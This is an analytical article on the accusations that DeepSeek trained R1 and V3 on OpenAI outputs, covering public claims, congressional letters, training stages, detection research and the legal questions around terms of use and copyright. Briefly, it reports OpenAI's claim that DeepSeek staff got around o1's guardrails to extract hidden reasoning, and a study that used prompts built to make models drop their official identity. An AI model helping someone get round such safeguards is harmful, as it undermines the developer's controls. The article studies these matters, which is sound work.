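# The 2025 accusations that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI models

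## What was claimed in January 2025, and the evidence from OpenAI's accounts

In the last days of January 2025, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said or suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its AI models on the output of OpenAI's models. Several versions of the accusation appeared within about two days, some much stronger than others, and later retellings have tended to repeat the strongest.

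DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released a large language model called V3, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, an enhanced version of V3 that writes out its reasoning step by step before answering. Very few models could do this at the time. The best known was OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024 and in full that December. DeepSeek reported that R1 rivalled or beat the leading American models on a range of benchmarks, including mathematical ones, and that it had cost a fraction as much to build. The widely repeated figure of $5.6 million was for training V3. R1 is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, but DeepSeek did not release the training data.

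Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reports that AI-related technology shares lost almost $1 trillion in value on Monday 27 January. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies train on, accounted for nearly $600 billion of the loss, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*. Investors worried that if a good reasoning model could be built this cheaply, the industry would need fewer advanced chips. The dispute over DeepSeek's training data therefore also raised the question of whether its costs were really that low.

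### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. In the simplest case, a developer collects many prompts, say a hundred thousand mathematics problems, and sends them to the teacher through its API, the paid interface that lets software send requests to a model and receive its outputs. The developer then fine-tunes the student on the prompts paired with the teacher's answers. This adjusts the student's parameters so that, given a prompt, it assigns a higher probability to each successive word (strictly, word fragment) of the teacher's answer. With enough pairs, the student starts to answer new problems roughly as the teacher would.

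Distillation is legitimate in itself. Developers use it to make a small model that will run on a phone, as Nolan (2025) explained in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*. But OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its outputs to build a competing model.

The most useful thing to copy from a reasoning model is its reasoning trace, the text it writes before answering, because the trace contains the method as well as the result. OpenAI hid o1's traces from users, so someone who wanted to distill o1 would have to use only the final answers or get the model to reveal the hidden reasoning. Nolan thought the final answers might be enough to help train a rival.

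A developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers. The student writes several answers to a problem, the teacher grades them, and the developer either keeps the good ones as training examples or turns the grades into rewards. The teacher's judgement then shapes the student, even if the student never trains on text the teacher wrote. Seetharaman and Arámburo described this as distillation when they covered the dispute for Reuters in 2026, though some people would not call it that. OpenAI went on to accuse DeepSeek of this, among other things.

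The word "distilled" has also caused confusion because DeepSeek used it for a set of models it announced alongside R1. DeepSeek made these by fine-tuning smaller open-weight models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama, on R1's outputs. The announcement was therefore not an admission that R1 itself had learned from an OpenAI model, which is a separate question.

### Who said what in January

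The most concrete allegation came from unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg. They said Microsoft's security researchers had seen individuals take a large amount of data out through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. The researchers believed these individuals "may be linked" to DeepSeek. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and largest investor, told OpenAI what it had seen. By late January the two companies were investigating whether the individuals had obtained the data without authorization. Microsoft declined to comment.

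Sacks told Fox News on 28 January that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled knowledge out of OpenAI models". He gave no details of the evidence. Asked about theft of intellectual property, he said only that "it is possible". He predicted that American labs would take steps against distillation and that this would "definitely slow down some of these copycat models". He also credited DeepSeek with "squeezing more juice" out of older chips.

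OpenAI was more careful than Sacks. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation. It told Axios that it had seen some evidence of distillation by "groups based in China", but didn't name a company. On 29 January it said it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would "share information as we know more". It declined to give Nolan details of the evidence when he asked. It did say that it had worked with Microsoft to identify attempts at distillation and had cut off the accounts involved.

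These remarks combine four claims: that people linked to DeepSeek took large amounts of OpenAI output (access), that DeepSeek trained its models on that output (training), that R1's quality or low cost relied on it (dependence), and that all this broke a contract or a law (unlawfulness). Some of these can be true while others are false. A company can collect millions of answers and never train on them, or train on them and end up with a model about as good as the one it would have built anyway. It can also break a contract merely by how it collected the answers, whatever it did with them afterward.

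| Statement | Access | Training | Dependence | Unlawfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's researchers, through Bloomberg's sources | Observed, by people who "may be linked" to DeepSeek | Not alleged | Not alleged | "Could violate" OpenAI's terms |
| Sacks, 28 January | Taken for granted | "Substantial evidence" | Hinted at ("copycat models") | "It is possible" |
| OpenAI to the press, on distillation in general | Implied | "Some evidence" | Not alleged | Not alleged |
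| OpenAI on DeepSeek, 29 January | Implied | "Indications", "may have" | Not alleged | "Inappropriately" |

Microsoft's researchers had watched data leave through the API, but even they were unsure whose accounts they were looking at. The strong accusation came from Sacks, who had not seen this activity himself and cited no evidence that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI had the records and an obvious commercial reason to make the most of them, but it said only that DeepSeek "may have" distilled its models.

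The wording is only weak evidence of what the company believed, because a company in the middle of an investigation, with lawyers checking its statements, tends to say less than it believes. Still, nobody in a position to know had yet said on the record that DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs.

The timing is consistent with the accusation. Autumn 2024 was after the preview of o1 and before the release of V3 and R1, so outputs taken then could have been used to train either DeepSeek model. But Bloomberg's sources didn't name the model that the group had been querying, so the outputs could also have come from one of OpenAI's older models.

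### What OpenAI told Congress

OpenAI had promised to share more information, and it next did so in a letter to Congress. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party quoted one paragraph of that letter in its report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published on 16 April 2025.

In that paragraph, OpenAI went well beyond "may have". It wrote that a review found DeepSeek employees had got around its models' guardrails "to extract reasoning outputs", which fits the suspicion that DeepSeek wanted o1's hidden reasoning traces. It also wrote that DeepSeek employees had used OpenAI models to "grade model responses and filter and transform training data". It pointed to reasoning structures and turns of phrase in R1 that resembled those of its own models, which is evidence from R1's behaviour rather than from accounts. It added that DeepSeek had probably also used leading open-source models to make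 synthetic training data.

In the sentence about extraction, OpenAI still claims only access, saying that reasoning outputs "can be used" for distillation. The sentence about grading is more informative, because a customer who asks a model to grade an answer or clean up training data has to put the answer or the data in the prompt. OpenAI could therefore see from its own records what the customer was doing, which it could not if the customer had only asked for solutions to mathematics problems. If the letter is accurate, DeepSeek employees were using OpenAI's models to help prepare training data. It is unclear from the quoted paragraph whether that data was for R1 and how much OpenAI's models contributed.

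The House Select Committee on the CCP also wrote that DeepSeek personnel had bought "dozens of accounts" under aliases. American industry leaders had told the committee they had "high confidence" that this had happened. From its meetings with them, the committee concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy leading American models.

The committee's finding probably adds little to OpenAI's own claims. It rests on what American AI companies told the committee, and OpenAI is the only one it quotes by name. A footnote cites OpenAI's letter as a document "on file" with the committee. A company takes some risk if it invents things in a letter to Congress, so the letter deserves more weight than an anonymous briefing, but no outsider has been able to check it.

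The claim also became stronger as people repeated it. The committee's section heading refers to "potential" distillation and its finding is "highly likely", but the press release, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), says DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models". Mahmood (2026), testifying to the same committee for the America First Policy Institute, quoted the "highly likely" finding but said it was about making R1 from OpenAI's models, whereas the committee had written about American models in general. Mahmood also said that independent reporting had corroborated the finding, but Bloomberg's reporting, at least, describes the same investigation by Microsoft and OpenAI, so it isn't independent. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026),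 a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says both OpenAI and Microsoft claimed in January 2025 that R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT. In fact, OpenAI said only "may have", and Microsoft said nothing.

OpenAI wrote to the committee again on 12 February 2026. In the memo, according to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing efforts to "free-ride" on the work of American labs. An internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had hidden where their requests came from to get past OpenAI's access limits. DeepSeek employees had also written code to query American models and collect the outputs in "programmatic ways".

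Both details are weaker than they sound as evidence of distillation. APIs are meant to be used by writing code to obtain outputs, so the code matters only if its purpose was to gather training data. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, so a DeepSeek engineer who wanted to use its models for any purpose would have had to disguise where the request came from. The concealment is good evidence that somebody knew they were breaking OpenAI's rules, but much weaker evidence of what they wanted the outputs for.

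OpenAI did offer a view on the purpose of this use. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) quotes OpenAI's judgement that Chinese developers and university labs were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors through distillation. OpenAI inferred this from the pattern of use, and its judgement covers a group of users that includes DeepSeek.

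The memo is also mostly about a later period. According to the Taipei Times, OpenAI complained that DeepSeek was gathering outputs to train the successors of R1. If true, that makes the original accusation somewhat more believable, since a company that did this in 2025 may well have done it in 2024, but it isn't direct evidence of how R1 itself was trained. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, did not make this distinction when he said Chinese firms would go on exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

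### What the accounts can and cannot establish

OpenAI has published no logs of the suspect accounts' activity, and the public does not know how many requests they made, when, to which models, or how OpenAI linked them to DeepSeek employees. "A large amount of data" and "dozens of accounts" are about the closest anyone has come to giving a figure for DeepSeek alone.

If OpenAI published its account logs, the prompts, outputs, volumes and payment details could settle whether DeepSeek staff had used its models. The logs would not show whether DeepSeek trained on the outputs, because training happens on DeepSeek's own machines, where OpenAI can't see it. Heavy automated querying also has other explanations. AI companies run their rivals' models through thousands of test problems to compare scores, and from the outside this can look a lot like distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out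 China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that companies trying to detect distillers by their behaviour face the same difficulty, since a benchmarking effort or a large business customer can trigger the same alarms. Nolan noted in January 2025 that without access to DeepSeek's internal data, OpenAI would find it hard to prove what the company had done.

Grading requests support the claim that R1 learned from OpenAI's outputs, for the reason given above, but they don't prove it. Proof would require DeepSeek's training data, a witness from inside the company, or traces in the model itself.

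The US government has since stated without qualification that DeepSeek used distillation to train its models. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI wrote in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), that DeepSeek had run organized campaigns since at least 2024 "to train its R1 and V3 models". They put the total taken at billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over millions of exchanges, but that total covers six Chinese companies together.

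The agencies also came closer than anyone before them to alleging that DeepSeek depended on distillation. They wrote that Chinese companies distilling on this scale develop models much faster and more cheaply. They also called the $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got by distillation.

This is the most serious version of the accusation, and intelligence agencies may know things about DeepSeek's internal workings that OpenAI can't. But the list of models DeepSeek is supposed to have copied doesn't fit the January 2025 story well. SecureWorld gives the list as four versions of Anthropic's Claude from 3.7 onwards, previews of Google's Gemini 2.5, xAI's Grok 4, GPT-5 and several variants of GPT-4. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* counts five OpenAI models. Everything on SecureWorld's list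 except the GPT-4 variants came out after R1.

DeepSeek could not have trained the original R1 on a model that didn't exist yet. The agencies probably used "R1" and "V3" loosely, to cover all the updates that DeepSeek released under those names during 2025. If so, only the GPT-4 variants could be relevant to the January 2025 accusation. The list doesn't name o1, the model that most people had in mind as R1's teacher.

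DeepSeek has left nearly all of this unanswered. It did not immediately reply to Bloomberg in January 2025. When the agencies published their advisory, none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. DeepSeek's denial, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper on R1, concerns the text that went into V3's base model. The company has not said whether the accounts belonged to its employees or what those employees did with the outputs.

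## Whether DeepSeek's models show signs of training on OpenAI outputs

Outsiders do not have R1's training data, so they have had to rely on DeepSeek's own account of the training and on the text its models write. If the account is accurate, some OpenAI output reached R1 through the web. DeepSeek could also have deliberately added more at a few later stages of training.

### R1's training, stage by stage

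DeepSeek described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which it released that January and later expanded. In the version *Nature* published that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the model's AIME 2024 scores at each stage of training. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students.

| Stage | What the model learned from, on DeepSeek's account | AIME 2024 score |
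|---|---|---|
| Base model (V3-Base) | 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books | 15.6% |
| Worked examples | A few thousand reasoning traces | 59.0% |
| First reinforcement learning | Rewards for correct answers | 74.0% |
| Larger supervised fine-tuning | About 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
| Second reinforcement learning | Rewards for correct, helpful and harmless answers | 79.8% |

DeepSeek says that V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". People had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for about two years, so anyone who crawled the web in 2024 would have picked some up. Nobody outside the company knows how many of these answers were in V3-Base's training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scored DeepSeek 0 for disclosing how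 it crawls the web. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, whose author also published a critique of the *Nature* article, likewise calls the disclosure about training data opaque.

The worked examples came from R1-Zero, an earlier model DeepSeek had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each problem, and DeepSeek kept the readable ones that reached the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek names V3 as the model that polished the traces, but at one point it says only "an LLM", so V3 may not have done all the automated rewriting. It matters who wrote these examples because a few thousand of them raised the base model's score from 15.6% to 59.0%.

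OpenAI text would have been much less likely to enter training during the first round of reinforcement learning. The model wrote its own answers, and a program checked them against a reference answer or, for code, ran tests on them. An outside model could have supplied some of the reference answers, but an answer that is just a number contains almost none of the reasoning behind it.

DeepSeek probably could have used OpenAI outputs deliberately most easily in the larger round of fine-tuning. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning traces that DeepSeek says its own partly trained model wrote. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself, and for these DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data. If that data included ChatGPT's answers, R1 trained on them too. DeepSeek's statement about V3-Base would still be true, because it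 covers only the web pages and books used in earlier training.

In the last stage of training, DeepSeek added reward models, which score answers. It trained the one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers ranked by V3. If an OpenAI model had done the ranking instead, its rankings would have influenced R1's answers. But this stage did little for R1's mathematics. It mostly improved scores on tests of what users like, such as AlpacaEval 2.0, where R1 rose from 62.1% to 87.6%.

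On this account, DeepSeek's own models did the kind of grading, filtering and rewriting that OpenAI told Congress its models had done for DeepSeek employees. Perhaps the account leaves something out, or perhaps the employees were preparing data for another model. Some of the grading may also have been innocent, since DeepSeek apparently had an OpenAI model grade R1's answers to report a benchmark score. Its table of results lists GPT-4-1106, an OpenAI model, beside its scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one model judges the answers of others. Benchmarking wouldn't explain why anyone used OpenAI's models to transform training data.

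### Whether R1 needed a teacher

o1's hidden reasoning traces count somewhat against dependence, since they made o1 much harder to distill than R1 itself later was, though OpenAI says DeepSeek employees found a way around this.

R1-Zero is the better evidence against dependence, because it learned to reason without any worked examples. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer *i* received a reward *r*ᵢ, mainly for being correct. DeepSeek then computed how much better each answer was than the rest of its group:

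*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The right ones get an *A* of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. This training uses no text from a teacher model. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The finished R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%.

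However, if all 16 answers are wrong, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the *Nature* paper, told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, that the method therefore needs a base model that already guesses fairly well. V3-Base may have guessed well partly because it was trained on OpenAI's answers from the web. DeepSeek says that V3-Base was trained on a lot of reasoning text, which helped it produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to choose among. R1-Zero shows that DeepSeek could get most of R1's mathematical ability without distilling anything after the base model, but not that the base model would have been as good if its web data had contained no ChatGPT answers.

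To address part of this worry, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before anyone could have posted o1's output online. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that the model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. So reinforcement learning can improve reasoning in a model that has never seen o1's text. But the score was far below DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 77.9%, and mathematics generated by earlier OpenAI models was on the web well before August 2024.

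Another experiment in the *Nature* supplement shows why a developer might be tempted to distill anyway. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% after DeepSeek gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size trained only to imitate R1's traces scored 72.6%.

During peer review, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They accepted that its base model had taken in whatever AI-written text was already on the web. The R1 paper's supplement adds that they did not "intentionally" include OpenAI's synthetic data in the cooldown, the final part of the base model's training. These statements don't cover the 200,000 non-reasoning examples used in fine-tuning, or whether anyone used an OpenAI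 model as a grader.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That seems fair, but there is a limit to how convincing a publication can be without the training data. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI examples. But he thought other labs' attempts to replicate the work showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them. This is a good reason to doubt that R1 needed OpenAI outputs, but weaker evidence that it wasn't trained on any.

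### V3's identity and R1's style

Much of the early suspicion came from V3 sometimes calling itself ChatGPT. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure this kind of identity confusion. They started with 50 prompts designed to make a model drop its official identity, then used software to find more effective variations. Another model judged whether the answers contradicted the facts about who had made the tested model.

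V3 contradicted them in 34% of attempts. In 25% it claimed to be another known model, such as GPT or Claude. The figure fell to 7% on the strictest measure, which excluded prompts containing words about identity. V3 was among the three most suspicious of the eight models compared, along with two other Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and GLM-4-Plus.

Lee and colleagues treat such slips as a sign of distillation, but their other results suggest a more ordinary explanation. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B claimed a false identity in 29% of attempts, more than V3 did. After Meta fine-tuned it, the figure was 8%. A base model probably picks up the sentence "I am ChatGPT" from the web, and its developer then has to train it not to say this. V3's score may mainly mean that DeepSeek didn't do this training thoroughly.

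They also used a model to rate, from 1 to 5, how similar each model's answers were to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. V3 scored 4.10, well above Llama's 3.63 and slightly above the 4.05 of Phi-4, which Microsoft built partly through distillation. This is better evidence than the identity slips because it concerns how V3 answers ordinary questions. But two models can answer alike because they were trained on the same web pages or because their developers wanted the same kind of helpful, tidy answer.

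Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported in March 2025 that 74.2% of the R1 texts it tested matched OpenAI's style. It used three classifiers, programs that sort texts by the model family that wrote them, and counted a match only when all three agreed. Copyleaks stood to gain from a striking result, but the bigger problem is that the classifiers had no category for DeepSeek. A program that can recognise only Spanish, French and German may well label Portuguese as Spanish because the two are similar. The result likewise shows that R1 writes more like OpenAI's models than like the other families the classifiers could recognise, but not how R1 came to write that way.

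### Comparing R1 with an older DeepSeek model

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) reports the most careful test so far. The test uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, averaged over the tokens. A student model should have a low loss on its teacher's outputs. But almost any model can predict the outputs of some teachers, so the candidate teacher with the lowest loss is often just the one with the most predictable outputs.

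To get around this, they also measure the loss under a reference, ideally an earlier model from the student's own family that never trained on the suspected teacher. The score for a candidate teacher is

*f* = −(loss under the student − loss under the reference)

A high *f* means that the student predicts the candidate's text much better than its predecessor did. With invented numbers for two candidates, it works like this:

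| | Loss under the student | Loss under the reference | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A, who writes plainly | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Teacher B, who writes unusually | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.50 |

The student predicts B's text much better than the older model did, so *f* correctly picks B as the teacher. Raw likelihood would pick A, because the student predicts A's text best, but the older model could already predict that text nearly as well.

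The method was accurate on models whose teacher was known. Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned small models, each on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers, and kept the 19 students that had improved at mathematics. *f* identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19, while raw likelihood was wrong for every student of two of the three teachers. They then tested seven real models that had learned from R1, six of them released by DeepSeek, and *f* identified R1 from ten candidates for all seven.

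The test of R1 used DeepSeek-MoE-16B as the reference. Both o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in November 2024, ranked near the top of the candidates. This is the best evidence for the accusation from the models themselves, but QwQ's high ranking makes it hard to interpret. DeepSeek could have trained on QwQ instead of o1, or QwQ could itself have learned from o1. It's also possible that R1 is just better at predicting step-by-step reasoning of any kind than the older reference model, which wasn't trained for it.

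The researchers also looked for a mark peculiar to OpenAI's reasoning models. In their tests, o1 and its successor o3 used unusually many characters outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. They copied o1's outputs and replaced each special character with a plain code (a bullet point becomes \u2022). Compared with its reference model, a model trained on o1's outputs should improve more at predicting the originals than the coded copies. The gap between the two improvements was 0.057 to 0.073 in four models the researchers had distilled from o1 themselves, and 0.937 in R1.

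R1's gap is 13 to 16 times as large as those of the models known to have been fine-tuned on o1's outputs. R1 could have been trained on far more o1 text than those models, which used only 1,000 examples each, but the choice of reference model is a more likely explanation for much of R1's gap. Each of the other models was compared with itself just before fine-tuning, so its gap measured only the effect of training on o1's text. R1 was compared with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which has 16 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion. DeepSeek changed nearly everything between the two models, including the amount of mathematics in the training data, and any of those changes could have made R1 better at predicting special characters.

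The choice of reference model greatly affected the gap for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The gap was 0.83 with the much older GPT-2 XL as the reference, but 0.32 with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family. Some of the drop may have occurred because GPT-OSS-20B had also learned from o1. But since changing the reference cut the gap by more than half, the gap can't be a direct measure of how much o1 text a model trained on.

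The ranking of teachers also depends on the reference model. With GPT-2 XL as the reference, the top-ranked teachers for GPT-OSS-120B were R1 and QwQ. Rawat and colleagues call this result, which would imply that OpenAI had distilled DeepSeek's model, highly uncertain. The ranking of R1's possible teachers deserves similar caution, because its reference, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, is not closely related to R1 either, though it is closer than GPT-2 XL is to GPT-OSS.

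Hidden reasoning traces also weaken the method. When Rawat and colleagues removed R1's traces and kept only its final answers, the method's accuracy on the seven real models fell from 100% to zero. OpenAI releases only summaries of o1's traces, so the method is weakest for o1, the suspected teacher. This may slightly strengthen the accusation, because missing traces should push o1 down the ranking, and it came near the top anyway.

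It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates taught a model than to pick the most likely teacher. The researchers set a cutoff using their own student models, but it was right in only 15 of 28 cases involving real models, about as good as chance. They validated the method on models that had one teacher and one final round of fine-tuning, whereas DeepSeek describes a different process for R1. They call their findings on R1 a "preliminary exploration". One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research, though they have published their code and reported results that are awkward for OpenAI too.

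It would be hard to separate deliberate distillation from web contamination even with a perfect version of these tests. If V3-Base was trained on web pages containing thousands of ChatGPT answers, it would have become better at predicting OpenAI's text, and reinforcement learning could then have strengthened the resemblance in R1. R1 might look the same if DeepSeek had bought those answers through the API. A developer could also knowingly download one of the large collections of ChatGPT conversations that people have put online, which would fall somewhere between the two.

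Using V3-Base as the reference would help, because it would cancel out much of what R1 inherited from the web, but Rawat and colleagues report R1's results only against the older model. OpenAI could run a sharper test, since it has the outputs it sent to the suspect accounts and anyone can download R1. It could check whether R1 predicts those outputs unusually well compared with similar ones it sent to nobody. If R1 did, the web would be a poor explanation, because most of the outputs sent to the accounts presumably never appeared online. OpenAI has not published such a test.

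## Terms of use, copyright and the charge of hypocrisy

If DeepSeek's staff collected OpenAI outputs and trained R1 on them, DeepSeek probably broke a contract and may have broken the law against unauthorized computer access. It almost certainly didn't infringe a copyright, so OpenAI has much less legal protection than accusations of "theft" suggest.

### What OpenAI's terms forbade

OpenAI's (2024) terms of use for ChatGPT, which took effect on 11 December, forbid customers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" or to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Neither ban was new. Henderson and Lemley (2024) quote similar wording from March 2023 in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. Fitzmaurice pointed out in *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI's content* that the terms make no clear reference to distillation.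 However, the first ban plainly covers distillation when it is used to train a rival model.

However, Bloomberg's sources said the data left through the API, which has a separate contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*. An undated version of those terms repeats the ban on competing models but lets customers extract data "as permitted through the APIs". Law360's *Is AI Distillation By DeepSeek IP Theft?* (2025) cites the ban on automated extraction against DeepSeek, but that ban probably doesn't apply to ordinary API requests.

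The ban on using outputs to develop competing models covers grades as well as copied text. A developer who had GPT-4 grade a rival model's answers during training would break the rule even if that model never trained on text GPT-4 wrote. If OpenAI's letter to Congress is accurate, DeepSeek employees did something close to this.

Anyone using the services from China, where OpenAI didn't offer them, had also got around a restriction.

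### Breach of contract

OpenAI's most natural legal claim is breach of contract. OpenAI would have to show that DeepSeek accepted its terms of use and broke them, and that the breach caused OpenAI a loss.

People accept the terms by signing up. If they signed up under aliases, OpenAI would have to work out who they were and show that they were acting for DeepSeek. The contract also binds only those who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley note that if a user posts ChatGPT's answers online, a competitor who finds them there has promised OpenAI nothing. So DeepSeek broke no contract merely by training V3-Base on web pages that happened to contain OpenAI's text. *License to Distill*, an analysis by Variant, an investment firm that wants distillation to stay legal, adds that many distillers buy outputs from resellers. OpenAI could sue the reseller, but it would struggle to reach the buyer unless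 the two had acted together.

OpenAI would need evidence of training to show that DeepSeek broke the ban on competing models, and its own logs can't contain that evidence. A breach of the account rules would be easier to prove. The Business Terms require customers to give accurate account information and forbid them to buy API keys from third parties. Opening "dozens of accounts" under aliases would break the rule on accurate information, whatever DeepSeek did with the outputs.

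A court might also refuse to enforce the ban on competing models. Henderson and Lemley give two reasons. One is that courts are suspicious of a company that sells to the public on condition that buyers don't compete with it. The other is preemption, the principle that federal law displaces conflicting state law. Contract claims fall under state law, and some courts will not let a company use a contract to recreate copyright protection for material that federal copyright law leaves free to copy. Courts disagree about how far this goes. Reddit accused Anthropic of scraping its site, and in March 2026, according to Variant, a federal court declined to treat Reddit's claims as copyright claims in substance.

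Federal copyright law is less likely to preempt rules about accounts, because they govern how a customer behaves rather than what the customer copies. But OpenAI loses very little when a customer breaks them, since a customer with a false name still pays for the answers. When the social network X sued the scraping company Bright Data, the court accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data but dismissed the contract claim. The only harm X had alleged came from the copying and sale of data, and the court held that copyright law preempted a claim for that.

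OpenAI's real loss, if any, was the business that went to R1. To recover damages for it, OpenAI would have to show that R1 won those customers because DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs. If DeepSeek could have built a model about as good without them, as the R1-Zero results suggest, the breach caused little of the loss. The Business Terms also cap each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If DeepSeek used aliases, that would help OpenAI prove wilful misconduct and avoid the cap.

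*DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* (Hulse, Newby and colleagues) says that distillation would probably breach a provider's terms, but that it is unsettled whether a court would award lost profits or order a company to stop using the student model. For R1, such an order would have come too late to do much good, since anyone could already download the model.

OpenAI's terms send most disputes to arbitration in California, and if OpenAI won there, it would have to collect from a company whose staff and business are in China. Commercial litigator Sarah Tishler told The New York Times that it would be "very challenging" to address such conduct through an American court, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Variant makes a similar point about Anthropic's possible claims against Chinese labs, saying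 that Anthropic might win a judgment but could rarely enforce it.

### Copyright

A copyright claim would avoid some of these problems, because copyright binds even people who never agreed to the terms of use. But OpenAI would first need to own a copyright in something DeepSeek copied.

American copyright protects only works by human authors. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the Supreme Court has since declined to hear the case (Karim, 2026, *Stealing the mind of a machine*). In a report published on 29 January 2025, the US Copyright Office repeated its view that writing a prompt doesn't normally make someone the author of the answer. According to Hulse and colleagues, the office also rejected the argument that the law had to change to meet foreign competition, including from companies that distill American models.

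Even if a court did find a copyright in the outputs, both of OpenAI's contracts assign to the customer "all our right, title, and interest, if any" in them. Anthropic's terms, as Henderson and Lemley quote them, make a similar transfer only if the customer complies with the rest of the contract. OpenAI's assignment has no such condition, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that DeepSeek lost ownership of the outputs by breaking the terms.

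OpenAI would struggle to show that R1 copies the model itself, because a distiller never sees the teacher model's parameters and the student model may have a completely different architecture. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that anyone can own a copyright in parameters, since an automated training process sets them, not a person. OpenAI might answer that its model is a kind of compressed collection of protected text. Winning with that argument could badly hurt OpenAI, because authors suing AI companies say roughly the same thing about the models.

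### Trade secrets and computer access

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids others to acquire that information by improper means, but lets people study a product they obtained fairly and work out how it was made. OpenAI's ordinary answers are unlikely to qualify as trade secrets, because OpenAI sells them to anyone with an account. An article on Mondaq proposes a more ambitious theory, in which the secret is everything the model has learned and the owner releases it only through controlled access. According to Variant, no court has accepted that outputs gathered in bulk can be treated as equivalent to the secrets behind them.

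The closest precedent is probably *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass scraping of life insurance quotes, even though anyone could look up a single quote online. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, doubts that this helps the AI companies, because the case involved a private database and alleged copying of software code.

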